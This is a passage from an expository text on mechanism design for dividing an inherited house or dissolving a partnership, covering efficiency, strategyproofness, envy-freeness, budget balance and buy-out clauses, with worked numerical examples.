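Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that the problem comes from concentrated ownership. Suppose two partners own shares $r$ and $1-r$ of a house, and their values are uniform from 0 to 1. Under an efficient rule, a partner with value $v$ gets the house with probability $v$, so her expected utility is $k_i + v^2/2$ for some constant $k_i$. If she refuses, she keeps a share worth $r_i v$. Her expected gain from taking part is

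$$k_i + \frac{v^2}{2} - r_i v,$$

which is smallest at $v = r_i$. She is willing to take part at every value only if $k_i \geq r_i^2/2$.

The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and with balanced payments the partners' utilities must add up to this. The $v^2/2$ terms average 1/6 each, which leaves $k_1 + k_2 = 1/3$. Both partners can therefore be willing exactly when

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 \leq \frac{2}{3},$$

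so each share must be between about 21% and 79%. If one partner owns everything, the left side is 1 and the rule needs a subsidy of 1/6, as Myerson and Satterthwaite found.

Mixed ownership works because a partner doesn't know whether she will buy or sell. A sole owner can only sell, so she always wants to exaggerate her value. A partner with half the house gains from exaggerating if she sells but loses if she buys. At a value of 1/2 she is equally likely to do either, so the rule doesn't have to pay her much to report her value honestly.

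Cramton and colleagues prove that partners with equal shares can always dissolve their partnership efficiently if their values come from the same distribution, but that efficient dissolution is never possible when one partner owns everything. Lundgren's *Ex Post Efficiency and Individual Rationality in Incentive Compatible Trading Mechanisms* (1988) similarly shows that when a group trades a commodity, some initial distribution of it generally makes efficient, honest and voluntary trade possible.

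For $n$ partners with uniform values, the same calculation gives the condition

$$\sum_i r_i^{\,n/(n-1)} \leq \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With three heirs, the limit is 0.75. Equal shares give 0.58, and a will that leaves half the house to Cara and a quarter each to Ana and Ben gives 0.60, so the heirs could divide the house efficiently in either case. If Ana and Ben had equal shares, Cara could own up to about 76% and efficient division would still be possible.

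With uniform values, the highest reporter can simply take the house and pay each of the others $1/(n+1)$ of her report, which is a third with two heirs and a quarter with three. With three heirs, a payment of a third would tempt the winner to report less, as shown earlier. At a quarter, the money she saves by reporting less exactly offsets the higher risk of losing the house and receiving less as a loser.

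This version also needs less cash. With two heirs, the expected externality mechanism may charge up to 50, while a payment of one third of the report never exceeds 33.3. Pommey illustrates the difference with ordinary auctions in *Asymmetric information liquidity and trade*. Two bidders with uniformly distributed values bid half their value if the winner pays her own bid, but their full value if she pays the second-highest bid.

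*Asymmetric information, liquidity constraints, and efficient trade* gives an exact condition for partners with limited cash. If $l_i$ is partner $i$'s cash and $C_i$ is the most the rule can charge her before she would refuse, an efficient rule exists if and only if

$$\sum_i \min\{C_i, l_i\} \geq (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j v_j\big].$$

For two partners with uniform values, the right side is 2/3 and $C_i$ is $(1-r_i^2)/2$. Equal partners therefore need about 67 between them. If Ana has only 20, equal shares fail however rich Ben is. But if Ana owns three quarters of the house and Ben has 47, the partners can succeed. Ben pays Ana 13.3 regardless of who gets the house, and whoever gets it also pays the other a third of their own report. The partner with less cash should own more, because she then has less of the house left to buy.

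### Limiting what a sponsor can lose

Shares are often fixed before anyone considers a sale, as in case B. A sponsor who wants efficient trade can then use the strategyproof rule from Le and colleagues, described earlier, which caps the deficit at 1/4 for uniform values.

No such rule can have a lower ceiling on its deficit. The deficit is the gain from the sale minus both a charge to Ana that depends only on Cara's value and a charge to Cara that depends only on Ana's. Both take part willingly only if neither charge is above zero on average. Suppose a buyer with value $v$ always meets a seller with value $1-v$. Each value on its own is still uniform, so the average charges don't change. The average gain over these pairs is 1/4, so the average deficit is at least 1/4, and the deficit must be at least 1/4 for some pair.

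Ana and Cara can still gain by colluding to misreport, but they can't push the deficit above 25 because the ceiling holds for every possible pair of reports.

Adding Ben as a second buyer makes the best rule much harder to find. For two buyers and one seller with uniform values, Le and colleagues calculate a lowest possible ceiling of about 0.24, while the simple rule based on a market price has a ceiling of 1/3. In markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the gap between the lowest ceiling and the average deficit shrinks towards zero as the market grows. In the uniform case, the average deficit for the whole market approaches 1/4, so the subsidy per trade becomes negligible.

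### Agreeing before anyone knows their value

People can sometimes commit to a rule before they know what the good will be worth to them, as business partners do when they write an exit clause into their founding contract. Each person then only has to gain on average over her possible values, a condition called *ex ante* individual rationality.

If Bayesian honesty is enough, early commitment removes the obstacle. In the uniform case, Ana and Cara can use the expected externality mechanism, with Ana paying a fixed amount between 16.7 and 33.3. Both then expect to gain, every worthwhile sale goes ahead, and the payments balance exactly.

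As Le and colleagues report, Jagadeesan and Tordjman (2025) found that early commitment also makes strategyproof rules possible. Trade can then be efficient without a subsidy if the buyer's median value is at least as high as the seller's. Partners whose values come from the same distribution can dissolve a partnership this way, whatever their shares.

For uniform values, one such rule uses a reference price of 50. If there is a sale, Ana pays the higher of 50 and Cara's value, and Cara receives the lower of 50 and Ana's value. If there is no sale, Ana pays any amount by which Cara's value falls short of 50, and Cara pays any amount by which Ana's value exceeds 50. If Ana values the house at 90 and Cara values it at 30, Ana buys it for 50. If Ana values it at 20 and Cara at 30, Ana pays 20 and gets nothing, so she would not agree to the rule if she already knew her value was 20.

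Le and colleagues show that efficient, strategyproof trade without a deficit is possible if and only if twice the average gain is at least the smallest deficit ceiling. In the uniform case, twice the average gain is 1/3 and the smallest deficit ceiling is 1/4, so the condition holds. Such trade is also possible whenever the buyer's average value is at least the seller's.

But these rules avoid a deficit without balancing exactly. To prevent deficits, the charges must total at least 1/4 on average, while the average deficit is only 1/6. So on average at least 1/12 leaves the group, which is half of the gain from trade. The fixed price of 50 misses some sales, but no money leaves the group, and the traders keep 1/8 on average instead of at most 1/12. Traders who care more about their own gains than about efficiency should therefore prefer the fixed price.

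Liu, Lu and Shi study sales where the buyer already knows her value and only the seller agrees to the rule before learning hers. Efficient trade with exactly balanced payments is possible when each trader's value depends only on her own information. In the uniform case, the seller's average gain under the pivotal mechanism is 1/6, just enough to cover the average deficit. Efficiency can fail if the buyer's information also affects what the good is worth to the seller.

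### Trading airport slots for credits

The same conflict arises when agents pay in artificial credits instead of money. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies airlines that hold landing and take-off slots at an airport whose capacity suddenly drops. If capacity falls by half, an airline with three slots in an hour is entitled to one and a half. It can take two slots and pay for the extra half in credits, or take one and receive credits for later hours.

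An airport could cover a deficit by issuing more credits, but this would reduce the purchasing power of airlines that hadn't traded. Kim and colleagues therefore require that trades don't dilute the credits of those who stay out. Since a sale between one owner and one buyer is a special case of their problem, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no rule can always combine this requirement with efficiency, honesty and voluntary participation.

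Their solution gives up the guarantee that honest reporting is always an airline's best choice. It divides the airlines into groups, runs an auction with a rising price in each, and uses the lowest of the resulting prices for all trades. An airline can gain from a false report only if it changes that common price, so its expected gain is small when that is unlikely. Smaller groups can make it harder for one airline to move the price, but they prevent some useful trades between groups. In simulations, the auction reduced the total cost of delays and cancellations compared with holding flights on the ground.

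## Fair and balanced rules that can be manipulated

Ana, Ben and Cara may know one another too well for a rule that assumes they know only the probabilities. They could go back to the envy-free payments for case A, where Ana takes the house and pays each of the others between 20 and 30. They would then have to accept that somebody may lie.

Who gains from lying depends on where in this range the rule sets the payment. As shown earlier, a payment based on the second-highest report gives Ben a reason to overstate his value, while one based on the highest report gives Ana a reason to understate hers. If the rule uses the midpoint, 25, all three have a reason to lie.

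### Why no payment formula removes the temptation

Tadenuma and Thomson (1995) prove in *Games of Fair Division* that every envy-free, budget-balanced rule for one good can be manipulated. To see why, suppose such a rule were strategyproof and paid each loser $x$ in case A. If Ana reported 60.01, envy-freeness would still require that she get the house, and she would pay each of the others barely more than 20. She must not gain from this lie, so $x$ can't be noticeably above 20. If Ben reported 89.99, he would still lose, but envy-freeness would require that he receive almost 30. He must not gain either, so $x$ can't be noticeably below 30, and no payment satisfies both conditions.

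This argument needs possible values just above 60 and just below 90, so it covers any rule that accepts every value in some interval. Limiting agents to a short list of values doesn't help much. *Characterizations of strategy-proof and fair mechanisms for allocating indivisible goods* (Ohseto, 2006) reports an earlier result that the conflict remains whenever agents can have more than three different values. *Strategy-proofness versus symmetry in economies with an indivisible good and money* (Kato, Ohseto and Tamura, 2015) proves the equal-treatment theorem mentioned earlier for $n$ agents who share at least $n+1$ possible values, which means at least four values for three heirs.

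Adding more heirlooms doesn't help either, because the heirs might all value everything except the house at zero, and the problem is then the same as with the house alone.

Sometimes giving the house to someone other than Ana wouldn't help the heirs either, because, as shown earlier, no transfers could then remove the envy. With one good, every envy-free allocation is therefore efficient. Ohseto uses the same argument for several identical goods when each agent takes at most one. Because an envy-free rule is efficient in these cases, it must be a Groves mechanism if it is also strategyproof, and no Groves mechanism always balances the budget.

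### What happens when everybody lies

If all the heirs misreport, their lies may partly cancel out. Suppose the winner pays each of the others a third of her own report. Ana reports 75, Ben 74.99 and Cara 0, so Ana takes the house and pays the others 25 each. If Ana reported less than Ben, she would get 25 in cash instead of a net gain of 40. If Ben outbid her, he would give up his 25 and pay more than 50 for a house worth 60 to him. None of the three can gain more than a cent by changing only their own report.

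This is almost a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports where nobody can gain by changing only her own. Ana could still save a fraction of a cent by reporting 74.995, and however close she gets to Ben's report, she can always save a little more by getting closer. Fujinaka and Sakai (2005), in *Allocations most realizable through strategic manipulation*, therefore study outcomes that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the agents can reach with reports where nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only her own.

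They prove that for a broad class of rules, these outcomes are exactly the ones that are efficient and envy-free under the agents' true values. The rules must be efficient and balanced, give agents with equal reports equal utility, and change payments only gradually as reports change. The rules must also leave each agent with at least $1/n$ of her reported value, a condition that every balanced envy-free rule for one good meets.

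Only envy-free outcomes remain in case A. Let $w$ be the winning report. A loser could always report just under $w$, and the rule would then have to pay her about $w/3$, so no loser will accept less. The winner must keep at least $w/3$, so she pays at most $2w/3$ in total, which is just enough to give each loser $w/3$. Let $x$ be this common payment.

Each heir can also secure a third of their true value by reporting honestly. If Ana has the house and pays $x$ to each of the others, $90 - 2x$ must be at least 30 and $x$ must be at least 20 to give Ben his third, so $x$ again lies between 20 and 30. If Ben had the house, he would need $60 - 2x \geq 20$, so $x$ could be at most 20, but Ana would need at least 30. Cara can't have the house for the same reason.

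The rule doesn't even have to be envy-free. If everyone reports honestly, dividing the inherited house's value according to the Shapley value gives Ana 55, Ben 25 and Cara 10, and Cara envies Ben. But Cara can raise her report and claim as much as he does. Once everyone misreports to their own advantage, Ben and Cara, who don't get the house, receive the same amount.

Manipulation also makes much of the choice between fair rules irrelevant. A family may choose the maximin solution to give everyone 30, but when members report strategically, the losers can end up with anything between 20 and 30. Fujinaka and Sakai also conclude that strategic reports lead to an efficient, envy-free outcome, but that a designer can't use the rule to pursue any other distributional goal. Fujinaka mentions an indirect procedure that leads to equal utilities if agents also avoid strategies that are never better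 than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Tadenuma and Thomson had already found the same match between equilibrium outcomes and envy-free outcomes. Fujinaka and Sakai explain that the earlier theorem mainly suits rules that may return several acceptable allocations, while theirs covers rules that always return one. The match also holds when housemates each take one room.

It fails when agents can receive several goods. In the earlier example, Ana values a piano at 50 and a clock at 20, while Ben values them at 40 and 30. Suppose a rule picks the efficient allocation and equalises reported utilities, and both agents claim that the two items are worth 70 together and nothing separately. The rule gives both items to Ana, who pays Ben 35. To win anything, Ben would have to report a value of at least 70 for it and pay Ana at least 35, which would leave him no better off. Ana can't gain by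 changing only her own report either. Yet each would have 40 instead of 35 if Ana kept the piano, Ben took the clock and Ana paid him 10.

Even with one good, the equilibrium result assumes that the heirs can predict one another's reports. Suppose Ana reports 70 because she expects Ben to be honest, while Ben reports 75 because he expects Ana to report 90. Ben gets the house, pays 25 to each of the others and is left with only 10. Ana gets 25, but she would have been left with 40 if she had reported 90 and had to pay 25 to each of the others under the rule. Ben can still sell her the house, which would raise total value by 30, but they would then have to bargain over a price, which they had hoped to avoid by using the rule.

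### How much a lie can earn

Some fair rules are harder to exploit than others. Andersson, Ehlers and Svensson (2014), in *Least Manipulable Envy-free Rules in Economies with Indivisibilities*, calculate the most each agent can gain by lying if she knows the others' reports and they are honest. This maximum gain is her utility in the envy-free outcome she likes best minus her utility under the rule.

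Ana's favourite outcome in case A is a payment of 20, which leaves her with 50. Ben and Cara both prefer 30. Their largest gains are therefore:

| Payment to each loser | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (money-Rawlsian) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 22.5 (Fujinaka's rule, values from 0 to 100) | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 23.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 25 (middle of the range) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
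| 30 (maximin) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sum is the same for every envy-free rule. Each heir's best outcome depends only on the values, and the utilities always add up to 90, so a payment that reduces one heir's possible gain must raise someone else's. For one good, the sum is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}(v_1 - v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest values. If Ben valued the house at 87, it would be only 2.

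Andersson and colleagues propose the rule that gives everyone the same possible gain, because it makes the largest one as small as possible. They start from each agent's favourite envy-free transfer and subtract the same amount from all of them until the budget balances. In case A, the favourite transfers are −40, +30 and +30, which add up to 20, so each heir gives up 6.7. For one good, the formula for the payment to each loser is

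$$\frac{v_1 + (n-1)v_2}{n^2}.$$

A group might instead want as few people as possible to have a reason to lie. Andersson, Ehlers and Svensson (2014), in *Budget balance, fairness, and minimal manipulability*, first show that if someone can gain by lying under one fair and balanced rule at a given set of values, someone can under every such rule. These rules therefore cannot be ranked by the number of situations in which they are manipulable. With a single house, someone can gain by lying whenever one person values it more than everyone else does.

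They therefore count the people who can gain. The best rule by this count finds the largest group who share the same favourite envy-free outcome, and chooses that outcome. Ben and Cara both want 30, so this rule pays them 30 and only Ana can gain from a lie. She can gain 20, whereas under the previous rule all three heirs can gain, but only 6.7 each. Paying 30 is better if Ana is honest or the others can check what she says. If all three are equally likely to lie and a small gain isn't worth the trouble, they should use the previous rule, which equalises the gains.

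A rule can also protect against lies by one named person. If it always chooses Cara's favourite envy-free outcome, she has no reason to lie, whatever the values are. But no fair and balanced rule can do this for two people at once.

Andersson and colleagues show that copying every person and house doesn't reduce the gain from misreporting here, although growth often does in markets for divisible goods. With two people like Ana, two like Ben, two like Cara and two houses, each person can still gain as much as before. The possible gains tend to be smaller in a larger group with more varied values, because the two highest values tend to be closer together. If values for one house are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the possible gains add up to 16.7 on average for three heirs and 8.2 for ten.

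### Staying honest and fair without exact balance

The heirs can have both honesty and envy-freeness if they let some money leave the group. The pivotal mechanism has both properties, but in case A the heirs lose the whole 60. Rebates reduce the loss, but the Bailey–Cavallo rule gives Ben 10 and Cara 20, so Ben envies Cara.

Ohseto finds the best rules that avoid envy. Under these rules, the heirs agree on a tentative price $p$ before anyone reports. The highest reporter takes the house and pays $p$, which all three share equally. If $p$ is below the second-highest report, the winner also pays the difference to an outsider. If $p$ is above the highest report, each loser instead pays the outsider the difference between $p$ and the highest report.

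| Tentative price | Ana's transfer | Transfer to Ben and Cara, each | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | 0 | 60 |
| 45 | −45 | 15 | 15 |
| 75 | −50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | −66.7 | 23.3 | 20 |

Whatever the tentative price, winning costs Ana 60 more than losing, as the Groves formula requires. The heirs lose no money if the price lies between the two highest values. Ohseto proves that any other strategyproof and envy-free rule is never better for anybody than one of these rules, and is worse for somebody. Knowing that values lie in a narrower range helps the heirs choose the price, but doesn't give them a better kind of rule.

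A tentative price as high as 200 would leave all three heirs 43.3 worse off than if they had given up their claims. If the values might all be zero, only a tentative price of zero guarantees that no heir pays without getting anything of value, and at that price the rule is the pivotal mechanism again.

They can avoid this by sometimes leaving the house unassigned. *Constrained-optimal strategy-proof assignment* (Sprumont, 2013) studies rules that allow this, treat agents alike, avoid envy and leave nobody worse off for taking part. The best of these rules form a one-parameter family, and the pivotal mechanism is the only Groves mechanism in it.

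Withholding the good can help, for example through a reserve price. Suppose the heirs set one at 50. If nobody reports at least 50, nobody gets the house or any money. Otherwise, the highest reporter gets the house and pays 50 or the second-highest report, whichever is higher. Each heir also receives the amount by which the highest report among the others exceeds 50, up to a limit of 25. In case A, Ana pays 60 and gets 10 back, while Ben and Cara get 25 each. Nobody is envious and no money is lost.

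The threat to withhold the house has to be real. If the heirs sold it to a stranger and shared the proceeds, they might report low values to bring about the sale. For three heirs whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the efficient allocation is worth 75 on average, and the rules compare as follows:

| | Average loss | Avoids envy | Can leave someone with less than nothing |
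|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 50 | Yes | No |
| Bailey–Cavallo | 16.7 | No | No |
| Tentative price of 57.7 | 11.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve price of 50 | 12.5 | Yes | No |

A tentative price of 57.7 gives the smallest average loss for that kind of rule. The loss from the reserve price includes the cases where the house goes unused.

### Several goods and outside money

With several goods, even honesty, efficiency and envy-freeness can be combined only for some kinds of valuations. Pápai (2003), in *Groves sealed bid auctions of heterogeneous objects with fair prices*, proves that no Groves mechanism is always envy-free if agents may value bundles in any way. Some Groves mechanisms are envy-free if all valuations are superadditive, meaning that bundles are worth at least as much together as apart.

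The pivotal mechanism is one of them. Without Ben, Ana could have added his bundle to her own, and by superadditivity this would have raised her value by at least what his bundle alone is worth to her. Ben pays for the loss he causes the others, so he pays at least that much. Ana would therefore gain nothing from having his bundle and payment instead of her own, and since she never loses under the mechanism, she does not prefer his place to hers.

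This reasoning fails if one car can replace another. Suppose Ana values each of two identical cars at 20 and both at 40, while Ben needs only one and values it at 30. The efficient allocation gives them one each. Without Ben, Ana would have had a second car, so he pays 20. Without Ana, Ben would have been no better off, so she pays nothing. Ben envies her because she has an identical car for free. A different Groves mechanism could compensate him in this case, but by Pápai's theorem it would produce envy in some other case.

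With subsidies from an outside sponsor, a rule can sometimes be both truthful and envy-free. One example is the rule by Goko and colleagues described earlier, which gives each agent a subsidy of 0 or 1, for a total of at most $n-1$.

A sponsor who wants agents to report truthfully can't simply pay the smallest subsidy that removes envy. Suppose there is one item, worth 1 to Ana and either 0 or 1 to Ben. If both want it and Ana gets it, Ben needs a subsidy of 1. If Ben doesn't want it, he needs no subsidy to be free of envy, but he would then gain by pretending to want it. To keep him honest, the sponsor has to pay him 1 in both cases. Truthfulness therefore requires a larger subsidy than envy-freeness alone, but still at most one unit per agent.

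### Comparing everyone with one reference bundle

A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if every agent likes her share exactly as much as the same reference bundle, which is some amount of money with or without the good. Envy-freeness instead compares the agents' shares with one another. If Ana pays the others 30 each in case A, the division is egalitarian-equivalent because everyone is as well off as with 30 in cash and no house.

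Kurashita and Sakai (2026), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, ask whether an auction can also be egalitarian-equivalent. They assume that each bidder wants one of several identical objects, nobody receives money, nobody loses by taking part, and bidding honestly is always a bidder's best strategy. An egalitarian-equivalent auction that meets these conditions usually can't allocate anything.

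With one house, the losers get nothing and pay nothing. If the reference bundle contains no house, the winner must also gain nothing, so she pays her full value and has a reason to understate it. If the reference bundle is the house at some price, every loser must be indifferent about buying at that price, which is possible only if all the losers value the house equally. Ben and Cara value it differently, so Ana can't get the house in this case. With $m$ objects, all bidders from the $(m+1)$th-highest value down must have the same value. This is guaranteed only when there is exactly one loser.

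Kurashita and Sakai then relax the honesty requirement to rule out only *obvious* manipulations, which are lies whose best case or worst case is better than that of telling the truth. Some efficient auctions meet this weaker requirement, but only because the losing bids might all be zero. An honest bidder would then get an object for free, though she will usually pay her full value. This is a very weak reason to expect honesty from someone like Ana, who knows that Ben is interested.

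### Who should name the price in a buy-out clause

Business partners often use a *buy-out clause*, which doesn't require them to report valuations. One partner names a price, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. This is *divide-and-choose* with money, in which one person makes the two positions equally attractive and the other picks one.

Suppose Ana and Ben own the house in equal halves and know each other's values. If Ana names the price, she sets it just above 30 for a half. Ben sells, because buying a house worth 60 to him at that price would leave him with slightly less than 30. This leaves Ana with about 60 and Ben with about 30. If Ben names the price, he sets it just below 45, Ana buys, and they end up with about 45 each. The envy-free payments for these two run from 30 to 45, and whoever names the price gets a payment close to the end they prefer.

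When values are private, naming the price becomes a disadvantage. Suppose each partner thinks the other is equally likely to value the house at anything from 0 to 100. Let $P$ be the price for the whole house, so that half of it costs $P/2$. With values and prices in hundreds, the other partner buys with probability $1-P$, and someone with value $v$ who names $P$ expects

$$(1-P)\frac{P}{2} + P\left(v - \frac{P}{2}\right).$$

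This is largest at $P = v/2 + 1/4$. Ana would name 70 for the whole house, and Ben would sell her his half for 35, leaving her with 55. If Ben had to name the price, he would choose 55, and Ana would buy his half for 27.5, leaving her with 62.5. Each would therefore prefer that the other name the price.

Averaged over all values, the partner who names the price gets 27.1 and the other gets 38.5. Together they get more than 98% of the highest possible total, since the house goes to the partner who values it less only when their values are fairly close. The main problem is the unequal split, which may make both partners reluctant to trigger the clause. It is therefore sensible to settle in advance who will name the price, for example by lot.

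The partner who chooses never envies the other. The partner who names the price can also avoid envy by naming her own value, but she usually expects to do better with another price. If Ana names 70 and the other partner, who values the house at 80, buys it, Ana receives 35 and would rather have bought the house herself.

People don't always exploit the first move even when they know the values. In experiments by Brown and Velez (2016), divide-and-choose did significantly better than an auction in which the winning bid sets the payment, and going first brought no advantage. They attribute departures from the theory in divide-and-choose mainly to reciprocity. If Ana names 30, Ben gets 30 whether he buys or sells, so he can punish her by buying, without losing anything himself. She would then get 30 instead of 60. A slightly higher price gives him a reason to sell.

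### When a manipulable rule is good enough

For a family, the possible gains from lying may matter less than the cost of preventing them. In case A, the family always loses 20 under the Bailey–Cavallo rule. The heirs' possible gains from lying under a fair and balanced rule also add up to 20, but that money would stay within the family. A manipulable rule compares even better when the two highest values are close, because a successful lie can then change the payments only slightly.

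Any balanced envy-free rule also gives honest people some protection. If Ben reports his true value of 60, he is sure to get at least 20, a third of that value, whatever the others claim. He may still miss out on a higher payment.

The risk is greater if one heir knows much more than the others. Suppose Ana knows that Ben's value is 60, while he has no idea what the house is worth to her. Under the maximin solution, she can safely report 61 and keep nearly all of the 20 at stake. A payment at the low end of the range would remove her reason to lie, and Ben would struggle to exploit it, since raising his report might make him overpay for the house. If Ben knows more, the high end is safer for the same reason.
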